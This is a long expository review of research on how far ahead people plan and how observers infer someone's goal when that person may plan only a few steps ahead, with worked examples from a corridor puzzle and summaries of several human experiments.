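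Discounting usually multiplies the weight of a reward by a fixed factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps away still has 35 percent of its full weight, and one 50 steps away has half a percent. A ten-step planning horizon instead gives full weight to rewards within ten steps and none to later ones. Kim and colleagues prove that no discount factor can reproduce this cutoff, because a positive factor multiplied by itself never reaches zero.

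A discounter who wants the red gem knows about the lock. It gets the gem after 10 steps if it fetches the key first, but needs at least 12 if its first step is to the right. It prefers the shorter route whatever its discount factor, so it goes left. Discounting might explain why an agent that prefers the red gem settles for the yellow one, which is nearer, but it doesn't explain going to the locked box without the key. A myopic agent would turn round if reminded of the key at the start, but the reminder wouldn't affect a discounter, which already knows it needs the key.

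Discounting can still mislead an observer when the agent's choices are also noisy. Suppose a gem is worth 1, steps carry no penalty and the discount factor is 0.9. For an agent that wants the red gem, stepping left is worth 0.35 and stepping right 0.28. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives the step to the right a probability of 0.48, close to a coin toss. The more distant the goal, the more random the agent's steps look. The full-horizon observer in the 2020 study used this discount factor, and in one maze this effect made it favour the red gem before step 9. An undiscounted version would not have this fault.

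The economics paper *Myopia and Discounting* shows that poor foresight can look like impatience. It considers perfectly patient people who can only picture the future inaccurately. A sensible person trusts a vague picture less and relies more on what such events are usually worth. If the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay t, the person acts as though future benefits had a weight of 1 / (1 + a × t), where a is larger the faster the picture blurs. With a = 0.1, an event ten steps away gets half weight. This curve is called hyperbolic discounting, and *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, 2015) allows for it when inferring what people value. It describes someone who underrates a distant key, but not someone who hasn't thought of the key at all and so gives it no weight.

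### What a short horizon gives for the corridor

To see what difference a short horizon makes to the observer, suppose that half of all searches from cell 0 are too short to reveal the lock. After a short search, an agent that wants the red gem plans to walk to the box, and after a longer one, it plans to fetch the key. If it reaches the box without the key, it sees the lock, and its next plan is always to fetch the key. Two percent of all steps go in the wrong direction by accident. These numbers are invented, and the 2020 model does not include accidental steps.

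If the agent wants the yellow gem, each step right has a probability of 0.98, so four in a row have a probability of 0.98⁴. If it wants the red gem, the probability of those four steps is half as large, because only half of the searches lead to the box. The other half would produce the same steps only through four slips in a row, which is too unlikely to matter. With equal priors, the probability that the agent wants red is therefore one third when it reaches the box. The first step back has a probability of 0.98 if it wants red and 0.02 if it wants yellow, which multiplies the odds of red by 49 and raises its probability to 0.96.

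The table compares the probability of the red gem with that from the earlier full-horizon calculation, in which β was 1.

| Where the agent is | Full-horizon planner | Short-horizon replanner |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One step right | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| At the box, after four steps right | 0.0003 | 0.33 |
| One step back from the box | 0.0025 | 0.96 |
| Back at the start | 0.5 | above 0.999 |
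| At the key | 0.9975 | above 0.999 |

After the first step right, the observer's opinion hardly changes until the agent reaches the box, because the agent made one decision at cell 0 and the next three steps only carry it out. The result here depends heavily on the agent sticking to its partial plan, as well as on the short search that produced it. If the agent searched afresh at every step, one that wanted the red gem would need four short searches in a row to reach the box, and the observer's probability for red would be down to 0.06 there. It would rise to 0.77 after one step back.

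The result also depends on how common the observer assumes short searches are. If it assumes they make up 4 percent of searches, roughly the share that stop within five states when r = 2 and q = 0.95, red has a probability of 0.04 at the box, 0.66 after one step back and 0.99 after two. At 1 percent, the figures are 0.01, 0.33 and 0.96. If it assumes there are no short searches, its model is the full-horizon model with rarer slips, and red returns to 0.5 only when the agent reaches cell 0. The observer can therefore recover within two steps even if it thinks short searches are quite rare, as long as it doesn't rule them out.

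The slip rate mainly affects how much the observer learns from the turn. If 10 percent of steps were accidents, the probability of red would still be 0.33 at the box but would rise only to 0.82 after one step back.

### The 2024 revision

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) changed the model for a program that helps people by interpreting both their actions and their instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' word-game study from the same year uses this version for an agent acting alone. Instead of keeping a plan, the agent now keeps an estimate, for each action, of the total cost of reaching the goal if it starts with that action.

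At every step, the agent searches a limited number of states near its current one. It uses its earlier cost estimates as the heuristic and corrects them as it goes, following Korf's idea of storing what earlier searches found. It then chooses an action by the Boltzmann rule, using estimated costs in place of true ones.

Randomness now enters when the person chooses an action, as in the full-horizon model, rather than during the search. The observer therefore needs only one set of estimates for each goal (and for each value of β, if that is uncertain) instead of many possible plans.

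The revision drops two features of the 2020 model. The agent replans at every step, so it does not stick to a plan. The search budget is also fixed, so the observer can allow for a mixture of short and long searches only by inferring the budget too.

The corridor shows how much the observer's inference depends on the agent's search budget. With a budget of one state, an agent at cell 0 that wants the red gem estimates a cost of 4 if it starts by going right and 6 if it starts by going left. With β = 1, it goes right with probability 0.88, the same as an agent that wants the yellow gem. The observer therefore learns nothing about the goal on the way to the box, where the probability that the agent wants the red gem is still 0.5. At the box, the agent estimates a cost of 2 in both directions, so it turns left with probability 0.5, compared with 0.12 if it wanted the yellow gem. The observer's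 probability for red rises to 0.81 after one step back and 0.95 after two.

This agent has learned that reaching the box is not enough, but not that it needs the key. Its estimated cost from the box has risen from 0 to 2, while the true cost is 14. At the next cell, both directions tie again, with an estimated cost of 3, and the ties continue all the way back. At each tie, the agent is as likely to return towards the box as to go on, so it has a 1 in 128 chance of walking the seven steps to the key without turning back. Stored estimates eventually get it out of a dead end, but slowly if it looks only one step ahead.

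In the word game, a budget of 100 and a β of 1 gave the closest match to people's guesses. The corridor has only 18 states (nine cells, with or without the key), so a search of 100 states can work out every cost exactly. The model then gives the same answers as the full-horizon planner, including 0.0003 for red at the box. The revised model is short-sighted only when the problem is too big for its budget. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fitted the budget of 100 to the guesses of people watching somebody stack blocks, so it describes how observers interpret a plan and does not measure how far ahead people plan when they act themselves.

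## How far ahead people plan

Psychologists can estimate how far ahead people plan by giving participants a goal, recording what they do, and finding the planning horizon that makes those actions most probable. This is the same calculation an observer uses to infer someone's goal, except that the goal is known and the horizon is inferred.

### Estimating depth from choices

The usual method is to write a planning program with an adjustable depth, run it on the problems that participants solved, and see which depth best predicts their choices. This only works on problems where different depths lead to different choices. If the nearest gem is also the best one to collect first, someone who looks one step ahead makes the same move as someone who looks ten steps ahead.

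The estimate also depends on how the program values states beyond the planning horizon. When the agent in the corridor goes straight for the key, a program that gives those states no value estimates a planning depth of ten or more, while one that assumes the agent already knows the distances needs a depth of only one.

Many different searches can end in the same choice. In one laboratory task, participants pick a route of three moves through a web with 16 positions to visit. They have only eight routes to choose from, but more than 2.7 billion ways to examine the positions before choosing. Researchers must therefore make assumptions about the search or look for other evidence, such as eye movements.

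### Searches that stop early

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 people use two keys to move between six boxes on a screen. Each key press led from the current box to one of two others and earned or lost a certain amount. Participants knew how many presses they had, from two to eight, and tried to finish with as much as possible. Eight presses allow 256 sequences. In half the trials, participants had to choose the whole sequence before making the first move, so they couldn't plan along the way.

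A model that searched every sequence to the end predicted 77 percent of people's choices. The fit improved when the model had a chance of stopping after each press and ignoring whatever came later. It improved again when that chance could be higher after a large loss, as it was for 40 of the 46 participants. The best model also included people's attraction to boxes where they had done well before, and it predicted 91 percent of choices.

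This model has no fixed horizon. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a search has a 20 percent chance of stopping after an ordinary press and a 50 percent chance after a large loss. The search then reaches a gain on the third press with a probability of 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If the first press brings a large loss, the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4, even though the gain is still three presses away.

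Huys and colleagues gave three groups different large losses (70, 100 or 140), while the largest gain was always 140. With a loss of 140, participants could always find an equally good sequence that avoided it. With a loss of 70, it often paid to accept the loss and collect the gain behind it. People did this in short sequences but often missed the opportunity when it came later in a longer one. The tendency to stop planning at a large loss was about as strong in all three groups, so Huys and colleagues consider it a reflex. Participants also weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but that alone could not explain the result.

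Someone who stops planning when they foresee a loss may avoid the path to a large gain two presses away because they never thought far enough ahead to see it. An observer who assumes a fixed horizon could easily conclude that they don't want the gain much.

Time pressure also makes searches shorter. *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) tested two groups of 15 people on about 400 rounds of a task with two choices per round. The first choice led to one of two pairs of options, and the second to one of four final pictures, one of which held a reward. Each option led to its usual result 70 percent of the time and to a rare one otherwise. The reward stayed behind the same picture for about five rounds and then moved. One group had two seconds for each choice, and the other had 0.7 seconds.

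People's choices after finding the reward showed how far ahead they were planning. Suppose someone's first choice has its usual result, their second has the rare one, and they find the reward. Someone who plans both choices ahead aims for the picture where they found it, so they change their first choice because the other option makes that picture easier to reach. Someone who plans one choice ahead knows only that the second pair of options turned out well, so they repeat their first choice.

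Both groups showed a mixture of the two patterns, but the group with less time planned only one choice ahead more often. Participants who relied more on past results for their first choice also tended to do so for their second, so some people seem to plan less than others in general. The task shows that people plan less far ahead under time pressure, but it doesn't measure how far ahead they can plan, because nobody could plan more than two choices ahead in it.

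The first choice earns nothing by itself, so to explain these results Keramati and colleagues had to assume that people use past results to judge what lies beyond their horizon. Huys and colleagues tried a similar assumption for the parts of the search that people skip, but it did not improve their model. The tasks may explain the difference. In the task with the boxes, every press had its own gain or loss, so even a short search gave people something to compare. Past results were also a poor guide, because the value of a box depended on how many presses remained. They still influenced people. With one press left in a certain box, participants chose to lose 20 rather than gain 20 about 40 percent of the time, apparently because the losing press led to a box from which they had often gone on to win a large amount.

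### Practice and playing strength

Board games allow much deeper planning. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board until one has four in a row. The game has about 12 quadrillion positions in which play can continue.

Their model uses a heuristic that counts patterns on the board and gives each kind a weight. It extends the most promising lines of play, drops poor ones, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. Its planning depth is the length of the best line of play it has found, including the opponent's moves. The model matched individual players best with a depth of 4 to 6, which is two or three of the player's own moves.

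Thirty people played the game in five sessions, and their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session. Their rating rose by 90 points, of which van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Depth also increased with practice among 1,000 people who played on their phones. In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned further ahead when they had more time but didn't play better, possibly because they also overlooked more patterns.

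Players reported looking fewer than four to six moves ahead, and earlier studies had also found lower numbers. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that later moves in the model's plans are vaguer than the first few, and that the model often continues searching after its decision has stopped changing. Both could make the model's depth larger than the number of moves a player would say they had planned. But eye movements support the model. The squares that ten players looked at correlated with the squares in the model's search (0.54 on average), partly because of lines that occasionally went seven moves deep.

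In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) place the study in a long debate about whether experts mainly recognise patterns better or search further ahead. The answer also affects depth estimates, because better pattern recognition amounts to a better heuristic, which can make a player seem to search further. Van Opheusden and colleagues show that their method can distinguish better pattern recognition from deeper search for patterns in the model, but they can't rule out that players also use patterns the model lacks.

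These figures describe people who have practised. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* contrasts quick, shallow thinking with an expert model based on van Opheusden and colleagues' players. The expert model runs 636 rounds of search to reach a depth of about five moves. Each round examines the moves available from one position, and an empty board has 36 of them. An observer who wants to work out how far ahead someone plans from how much they search therefore needs to know how many moves are available and how good the heuristic is.

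### Adjusting depth to the problem

In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's planning horizon, the distance they look ahead, is the same in every problem. Participants were given 90 puzzles on their phones. Each puzzle showed a grid with four to eight gems, and participants had 60 seconds to trace a path through all the gems without crossing any point twice. The analysis covered the 65 of the 160 recruits who tried at least 80 puzzles, so it probably left out the less committed ones.

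Here, depth means the number of gems in the plan. A planner with a depth of 1 takes the shortest path to the nearest gem, then to the next nearest, and so on. This solves some of the puzzles but leads to a dead end in others, which require planning a path through several gems at once. The minimum depth needed to solve a puzzle ranged from 1 to 8.

Eluchans and colleagues ran planners of all eight depths 500 times on each puzzle. They compared the number of gems the planners collected with the number people collected before first backtracking. For puzzles of each minimum depth, the planner with that same depth most often fitted best. A model that used each puzzle's minimum depth also fitted better overall than any model with a fixed depth.

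Participants didn't know the minimum depth, so they must have had some way of finding or at least matching it. They could have started with a short plan and extended it when they saw that it led to a dead end, or judged from the general layout how much planning the puzzle needed, but the experiment doesn't show which they did.

The evidence that people adjusted their depth is also weaker when the planners can make random mistakes. Eluchans and colleagues added these because the original planners predicted the most common results well but not how much people's results varied. With random mistakes included, the adaptive planner still explained people's behaviour better than planners with fixed depths of 1 to 7, but a planner with a fixed depth of 8 explained it equally well. That planner always considers the whole remaining route, because no puzzle had more than eight gems.

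This doesn't support the usual full-horizon model, however. A version with Boltzmann noise fitted worse than the version with purely random moves. The best-fitting rate of random moves also rose with the puzzle's minimum depth (a correlation of 0.6), whereas the usual model has the same β for easy and hard problems. An observer who keeps the full-horizon planner would at least have to expect more mistakes on puzzles that need more planning.

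The shortest path was the worst of seven predictors of which points people passed through. The best was how well connected a point was to other well-connected points. Eluchans and colleagues suggest that people take longer routes through such points to keep their options open. This makes sense for someone who hasn't planned the whole route, but an observer who compares every step with the shortest path would count the detour as a mistake or as evidence for another goal.

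### Whether people spend the effort well

Planning further ahead takes time and effort, so a sensible planner stops when more thinking is no longer worth it. The task with the web of 16 positions is used to test whether people do this by making part of their search visible. Each position has a hidden reward of −10, −5, 5 or 10. Participants have to click on a position to see its reward, and each click takes three seconds.

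A route passes through three positions and can be worth at most 30, so someone who finds a route worth 30 should stop clicking. If the first position on a route is worth −10, the whole route can bring at most 10, so it is usually better to look elsewhere. In four experiments, people's clicks broadly followed the best strategy researchers could calculate, and people changed their approach when the structure of the rewards changed. No single rule of thumb explained their clicks as well. However, they were biased towards looking at positions in the order they would visit them, even when another order was better.

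Giving up on a path after a large loss can therefore be a good use of effort when people don't know what comes next. The participants in Huys and colleagues' experiment did it even when it left them worse off, so they may have been applying a habit that works well elsewhere. The clicking task also makes good planning easier, because the rewards stay on the screen and participants don't have to remember them.

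Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, address the same trade-off for planners that search to a limited depth and then rely on past results. In their theory, how far and in which direction a planner looks depends on the value of the information that a deeper search would provide. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* also offers some evidence from outside the laboratory that people think longer when thinking is more useful, based on the time players take over their moves.

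### Planning over subgoals

A subgoal is an intermediate result that someone aims for on the way to a goal, like the key in the corridor. In hierarchical planning, people first decide which subgoals to reach and in what order, and work out the individual steps later. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* proposes that people choose subgoals that make it easier to plan the individual actions. This predicted people's choices well in a large experiment.

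In the corridor, the plan "get the key, then go to the box" has two parts but covers ten steps. If every distance were ten times as long, the plan would cover a hundred steps and still have two parts. An agent that looks two subgoals ahead can make this plan, but one that considers only the next subgoal may go straight to the box.

This also affects which mistakes an observer should expect. The short-horizon model from 2020 predicts that people overlook a distant key far more often than a nearby one, but someone who plans over subgoals might think of either equally easily. Eluchans and colleagues' puzzles, which used grids of three sizes, offer some evidence. On puzzles that people could solve by always taking the nearest gem, success stayed about the same as the grids grew, which suggests that distance alone did little harm. Across all the puzzles, though, people did worse both on larger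 grids and on puzzles that needed deeper plans. Larger grids also had more gems, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more steps from that of more subgoals.

Eye movements show how people divide up a route. In *Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation*, Zhu, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022) had people look for a banana in five virtual arenas, ranging from an open space to a maze. The banana vanished shortly after they spotted it, and they had to go to where it had been. On successful trials, their paths were only about 1.1 times as long as the best ones, even in the maze. Their eyes often ran quickly along the route they were about to take, and on winding routes their gaze concentrated on one turn at a time. People who seem to be thinking only about the next turn can therefore be following a route that is close to the best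 one.

In Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo's *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (2026), 34 people studied maps in virtual reality for 15 seconds each, then steered a boat through the landscape from memory. They had to collect two goals but saw three or six places where the goals might be. As the 15 seconds passed, their gaze moved closer to the starting point. Gordon and colleagues take this as a sign of hierarchical planning, in which people settle the distant goals and subgoals before the details of the route.

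Researchers estimated planning depth by comparing where people looked with the shortest paths through one, two, three or four possible goal locations. Gaze matched a path through three or four locations in 81 percent of trials for the best-performing third of participants and 74 percent for the worst-performing third. Deeper planning was associated with better results only on the most complex maps, which fits the idea that people gain from planning further ahead only when the problem requires it. But someone who looks at four locations may be comparing them rather than planning to visit them in sequence.

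People even plan their eye movements. Hoppe and Rothkopf (2019), in *Multi-step planning of eye movements in visual search*, asked participants to find a hidden target inside a shape and gave them time for either one or two looks. For two of the four shapes, the best place to look first depended on whether there would be a second look, and on those shapes participants looked somewhere different first when they had time for two. A model that planned both looks together explained this better than a model that chose one look at a time.

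### What counts as a step

Estimates of how many steps ahead people plan are often similar, but they don't refer to the same amount of planning, because what counts as a step differs between tasks. In *The Planning Horizon for Movement Sequences*, people prepared about three to four movements in advance. Eluchans and colleagues cite earlier estimates that top chess players look 3.6 to 5.4 moves ahead on average, but also an estimate of 13.8 for grandmasters.

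| Study | One step | Estimated depth | Largest depth the study could find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoppe and Rothkopf | One look | 2 | 2 |
| Keramati and colleagues | One choice between two options | A mixture of 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Huys and colleagues | One key press | No fixed depth | 8 |
| van Opheusden and colleagues | One move by either player | 4 to 6 | The rest of the game |
| Eluchans and colleagues | One gem | 1 to 8, depending on the puzzle | 8 |
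| Gordon and colleagues | One possible goal location | Mostly 3 or 4 | 4 |

Some of these tasks limited how far ahead people could plan so tightly that they could only have produced small numbers. But van Opheusden and colleagues' game allowed much longer plans than people seem to have made, so there is good evidence that people search only a small part of a large problem. There is much less evidence that they stop after a particular number of physical steps, because a path through eight gems can cross most of a grid, and a single turn in a maze can take someone a long way.

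The limit may not be sharp either. *The Planning Horizon for Movement Sequences* suggests that people give most of their attention to the next movement and less to each later one. Similarly, van Opheusden and colleagues' model plans the first moves firmly and the later ones loosely. So a person may have a rough idea of the whole route but exact plans only for its beginning.

### The trouble with one fixed horizon

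An observer who assumes a fixed horizon must also assume that people either always notice a distant obstacle or never do. Suppose again that 2 percent of the agent's steps in the corridor are accidents, and that both gems are equally likely to be the goal at the start. The table gives the probability that the agent wants the red gem, under three assumptions about an agent with that goal. It covers one agent that goes left from the start, towards the key, and another that walks right to the box and then turns back.

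| Searches that are too short to reveal the lock | After one step left | At the box, after four steps right | One step back from the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| None | 0.98 | below 0.000001 | below 0.00001 |
| Half | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.96 |

An observer has to allow for both searches that are too short and searches that are long enough to do well both when the agent fetches the key and when it overlooks it. If the observer assumes that all searches are too short, it learns nothing when the agent goes left to fetch the key, because a step left would be an accident whichever gem the agent wanted. Assuming that no searches are too short makes the observer almost certain of the wrong goal when the agent overlooks the key.

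The short-horizon model from 2020 allows for both, but it draws its search budgets from the same distribution regardless of how hard the problem is or whether the agent is in a hurry. The experiments suggest that an observer should expect more short searches from people with little time or experience, and fewer when people can see that a short plan will fail.

Nobody has measured how common short searches would be in the corridor. Adults who can see all of it and have plenty of time might nearly always fetch the key first, since the plan has only two parts.

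## Whether people assume short planning when they read others

In a 2006 study by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello, the infants who helped adults after a failed attempt had to work out what the adult was trying to do, but not how far ahead the adult was planning. The adult may have failed because something slipped or a lid was stuck, rather than because the plan was too short. An observer who assumes full-horizon planning but allows for noise could also recognise the goal, as long as most of the attempt pointed towards it.

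Evidence about how people plan doesn't show how far ahead they assume others plan either, because they may expect more or less of others than of themselves. They may expect more because it is easier to ask what would be sensible than to guess what another person overlooked. They may expect less when, for example, they know the answer to a puzzle and think a beginner will miss it. People's skill at planning can also differ from their skill at reading plans. In *Leave a trace*, Teo, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that people who played suspects changed their behaviour strategically when they had something to hide. People who played detectives became less certain when a suspect might be deceiving them. Teo and colleagues suggest that people plan deception well but struggle to reason about other people's deceptive plans, though they acknowledge other possible explanations for the detectives'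 uncertainty.

Researchers study what people assume about others using the same method as Baker and colleagues. They ask viewers what an agent's goal is, then check which simulated observer's answers are closest to the viewers' answers.

### The first comparison with human judgements

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made this comparison in a pilot study for their 2020 paper. Eight people watched ten animations of the puzzle Doors, Keys & Gems and judged the agent's goal every six steps. Six of the animations contained a detour or a failure. Their average judgements correlated at 0.89 with those of the observer that assumed a short-horizon replanner, and at 0.51 with those of the one that assumed a full-horizon planner.

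In one animation, which resembles the corridor, the agent picks up a key, passes a second one, unlocks a door, and then turns back for the second key, which it needs to reach the blue gem. Until it turns back, it seems to be heading for the yellow gem. People's judgements had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the short-horizon observer, which switched to blue when the agent turned back, and 0.80 with those of the full-horizon observer. The full-horizon observer still gave yellow a high probability after the turn, because the Boltzmann rule makes it fairly likely that an agent will undo an earlier step by accident.

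Eight people is a very small sample, and the gap between 0.89 and 0.51 can't be put down to the horizon alone, because the two observers differed in other ways. The full-horizon observer discounted later rewards, which caused some of its odd answers, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues chose its noise setting to bring its answers closer to the range of people's. They also changed the short-horizon observer's heuristic between puzzles. In three of the four puzzles they illustrate, the heuristic ignored both walls and doors, and in the other it ignored only the doors.

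### Short plans, slips and misspellings

In 2021, Alanqary and colleagues ran a larger study with a fairer comparison. Their full-horizon observer did not discount, and they fitted its noise to people's answers. They also extended the short-horizon model to allow three kinds of mistake. An agent could make too short a plan, do something it had not planned, or briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, as when someone misspells a word. They then removed one kind of mistake at a time to see which ones the model needed to match people's judgements.

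The first experiment used the gem puzzle again, and the analysis included 18 people. Each person watched 16 animations and picked the gem or gems that seemed most likely to be the agent's goal. They earned more if they gave the true goal a higher probability. Some agents took an efficient route. Others took a few false steps and corrected themselves, went back for a key they had neglected, or used up their keys and could never reach the gem they wanted. Alanqary and colleagues left out the third kind of mistake, such as misspelling a word, because it is unlikely when the goal is a gem.

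In the second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell a word, and viewers knew the five possible words in advance. The analysis covered 27 people, who each watched ten of 16 animations and gave an answer after every two actions. Here a short plan meant that the agent put a block on top of one it would need later, and a slip meant that it dropped a block in the wrong place or picked up the block next to the one it wanted.

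The table shows which version of the model came closest to people's judgements. The combined model includes every kind of mistake the experiment allowed for.

| Mistake in the animation | Gem puzzle | Word stacking |
|---|---|---|
| All animations together | Combined model (correlation 0.87) | Combined model (correlation 0.86) |
| Short plan that puts the goal out of reach | Combined model | Not included |
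| Short plan that the agent has to undo | Combined model | Other versions, slightly |
| Slip | Versions with action noise alone, slightly | Other versions, slightly |
| Misspelt word | Not included | Combined model |

In the gem puzzle, people seem to have allowed for short plans. The versions with action noise alone did slightly better on slips but much worse on both kinds of short plan. People also seem to have allowed for slips, because the version without slips did much worse when the agent took a few false steps.

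The word-stacking results are weaker evidence about the planning horizon. The combined model performed best overall, but its advantage came from misspellings. When an agent that wanted to spell "pear" stacked "paer", people named "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the tower. The Boltzmann model rated words such as "reap" as more likely, because the agent could reach them from there in fewer moves. But on short plans, the Boltzmann model matched people well. Alanqary and colleagues suspect that the mistakes in these plans looked like slips because the agent needed only one or two actions to undo them. A short horizon makes a clear difference only when the agent follows a bad plan for some time.

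### A gem locked out of reach

One animation from the gem puzzle distinguishes the two views especially clearly. The agent wants a red gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. At step 8, the agent uses its key on the first door without first collecting the two other keys in the maze. It then walks to the second door and gets stuck.

People named the red gem as soon as the agent opened the first door, and the combined model also gave red a high probability at that point. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of red fell at the same step, because spending the key on that door is about the worst possible move for a full-horizon planner who wants the red gem. The probability of yellow rose, because yellow was the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

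This is better evidence for short planning than the animations in which the agent turns back. A full-horizon observer that allows for changes of goal, like the one in Baker and colleagues' study, can also infer the right goal quickly after a turn, but neither the 2020 pilot nor Alanqary and colleagues' study included one. A change of mind doesn't explain the wasted key as easily, because someone who has just decided on the red gem still has good reason to save the key.

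Viewers could have named the red gem for other reasons, though. They may have thought the agent didn't know that each key works only once, which is a mistaken belief rather than a short plan. Alanqary and colleagues leave mistakes about how the world works for later research. Viewers may also have picked the red gem simply because the door stood in front of it, and none of the comparison models relied on direction alone. Or they may have assumed that the agent opens the first door it comes to out of habit. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, tested whether people's understanding of others includes habits, and *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* cites their work as evidence that it does.

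After each of the last two animations, Alanqary and colleagues asked people whether the agent had made a mistake. In the gem puzzle, 81 percent noticed a mistake when there was one, and nobody reported one when there wasn't. But people answered this question when the agent was already stuck, so their answers don't show whether they saw the problem before the agent did. They may not have seen it at step 8, when they named the red gem.

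In word stacking, 70 percent of people noticed a mistake, but people correctly identified slips only 20 percent of the time. Alanqary and colleagues conclude that people can infer a goal accurately without consciously recognising the mistake. If so, asking people how far ahead they think someone is planning may not reveal what they assume when they infer that person's goal.

### Fitted settings and chosen animations

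Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's settings to match the same answers they then scored it on, which favours the combined model because it has more settings to adjust. To check for this, they compared the models across all the settings they had tried, and the combined model did better with nearly all of them. In a workshop version of the study, they fitted the settings separately for each animation, on the theory that people adjust their expectations to the individual they are watching. The correlations were 0.88 for the gem puzzle and 0.89 for word stacking, only slightly higher than with one set of settings for each experiment. The model's success therefore doesn't seem to depend on finely tuned settings.

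In both experiments, the combined model matched people best with an average search budget of 18 states, the smallest of the four averages its settings allowed (the others were 36, 38 and 76). In the gem puzzle, the full-horizon observer fitted best with a β of 0.125, the lowest of the six values tried. The researchers didn't try lower values for either, and these might have fitted even better.

An agent with a β of 0.125 chooses its direction almost at random. In the corridor, it would step away from the gem it wants 44 percent of the time. An observer that assumes this β gives the yellow gem a probability of only 0.73 when the agent reaches the box, and the red gem only 0.68 when the agent reaches the key. This observer avoids being confidently wrong, but learns very little from watching an agent take eleven steps.

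The choice of animations also matters, because three of the four groups in each experiment contained a mistake, and viewers who see one agent after another go wrong may start to expect it. Such animations help distinguish the models, which make similar predictions when an agent acts efficiently, but they can't show how often people allow for short planning in everyday life. Alanqary and colleagues calculated the margin of error of 0.04 around the correlation of 0.87 by resampling the viewers' answers, so it reflects how much the result might change with other viewers, but not with other animations.

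### Observers who miss the better plan

Suppose someone watching the agent in the corridor hasn't noticed the key. They will think a step to the right makes sense for either gem. Their judgement will look like that of an observer who assumes short planning, but they have missed the better route themselves and assumed nothing about the agent's horizon.

Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, argue that people can't evaluate every possible plan when they infer someone's goal, so they consider only a few that are easy to predict. They call this tendency plan predictability bias. In their example, a robot wants to go through either an orange door or a green one, and must first build a key of the same colour from three parts. There are several copies of the parts, so each key can be built in many ways. The robot's path is not the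 shortest one for the orange key, so a full-horizon observer infers that it wants the green door, but Nakahashi and Yamada say that people often choose orange.

In a test of this idea, 47 adults in Japan saw part of an agent's path as it collected coloured shapes to make an item. Each item needed two to four kinds of shape, which the agent always collected in the same order, and there was more than one copy of each shape. In each of nine tasks, participants rated four possible items on a seven-point scale. The full-horizon observer compared the agent's path so far with all the other ways of making each item, so it gave an item a lower score if there had been a better way to start. The alternative gave more weight to plans that were easy to complete from the agent's current position. Participants' average ratings correlated at 0.765 with the full-horizon observer and 0.916 with the alternative.

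The full-horizon observer matched people less well in tasks where the agent had more kinds of shape left to collect (correlation −0.71). The alternative showed no such decline. This fits Nakahashi and Yamada's explanation, because each remaining kind of shape multiplies the number of plans an observer would have to consider.

The full-horizon model assumes that the agent chooses a complete plan and then follows it, while the alternative allows the agent to change its plan along the way. But both models include only complete plans for an item, so neither limits how far ahead the agent looks. People can therefore depart from the full-horizon model without assuming that others plan only a few steps ahead. Researchers could separate the two explanations by showing viewers the best route before the animation starts. Viewers who know about the key and still think that an agent walking to the box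 may want the red gem must be allowing for the agent's oversight. None of these experiments included such a test.

Nakahashi and Yamada designed the nine tasks so that their two models would disagree about the most likely item, which probably makes the gap larger than it would be in ordinary situations. Many participants had a strong bias towards predictable plans, but some had little or none, and a few matched the full-horizon observer better. The full-horizon observer's correlation with individual participants' ratings averaged 0.51, compared with 0.765 for the group's average ratings. The alternative averaged 0.74 when Nakahashi and Yamada adjusted the strength of the bias to each person. A model can therefore correlate highly with average judgements, as the gem studies report, even when people read others in different ways.

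### Guessing among hundreds of words

Viewers may also fail to think of the right goal. In the 2024 word game, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues told viewers only that the goal was an English word of three to eight letters. They recruited 100 people and showed each person eight of 16 scenarios. At every pause, viewers could type new guesses and delete old ones. A viewer whose list contained the right word earned ten cents divided by the number of guesses on the list.

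Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared three simulated observers. The exhaustive observer checked the agent's actions against every word the blocks could spell. The guessing observer completed partial words without checking them. The third guessed a few words and checked only those, as the researchers think people do.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues measured how close each observer came to people's guesses by dividing the probability that the two had in common by the total that they covered between them. If people are split evenly between "take" and "make", for example, and a model is certain of "take", the overlap is 0.5 out of 1.5, or 0.33. They preferred this measure to a correlation, which can be high just because both sides give almost every word a probability of zero. The correlations in the earlier studies deserve some caution for the same reason, although the problem matters less with three gems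 than with hundreds of words.

| Observer | Overlap with people's guesses |
|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 0.31 |
| Guessing only | 0.30 to 0.32 |
| Guessing and checking | 0.33 to 0.36 |
| One half of the participants compared with the other | 0.44 |

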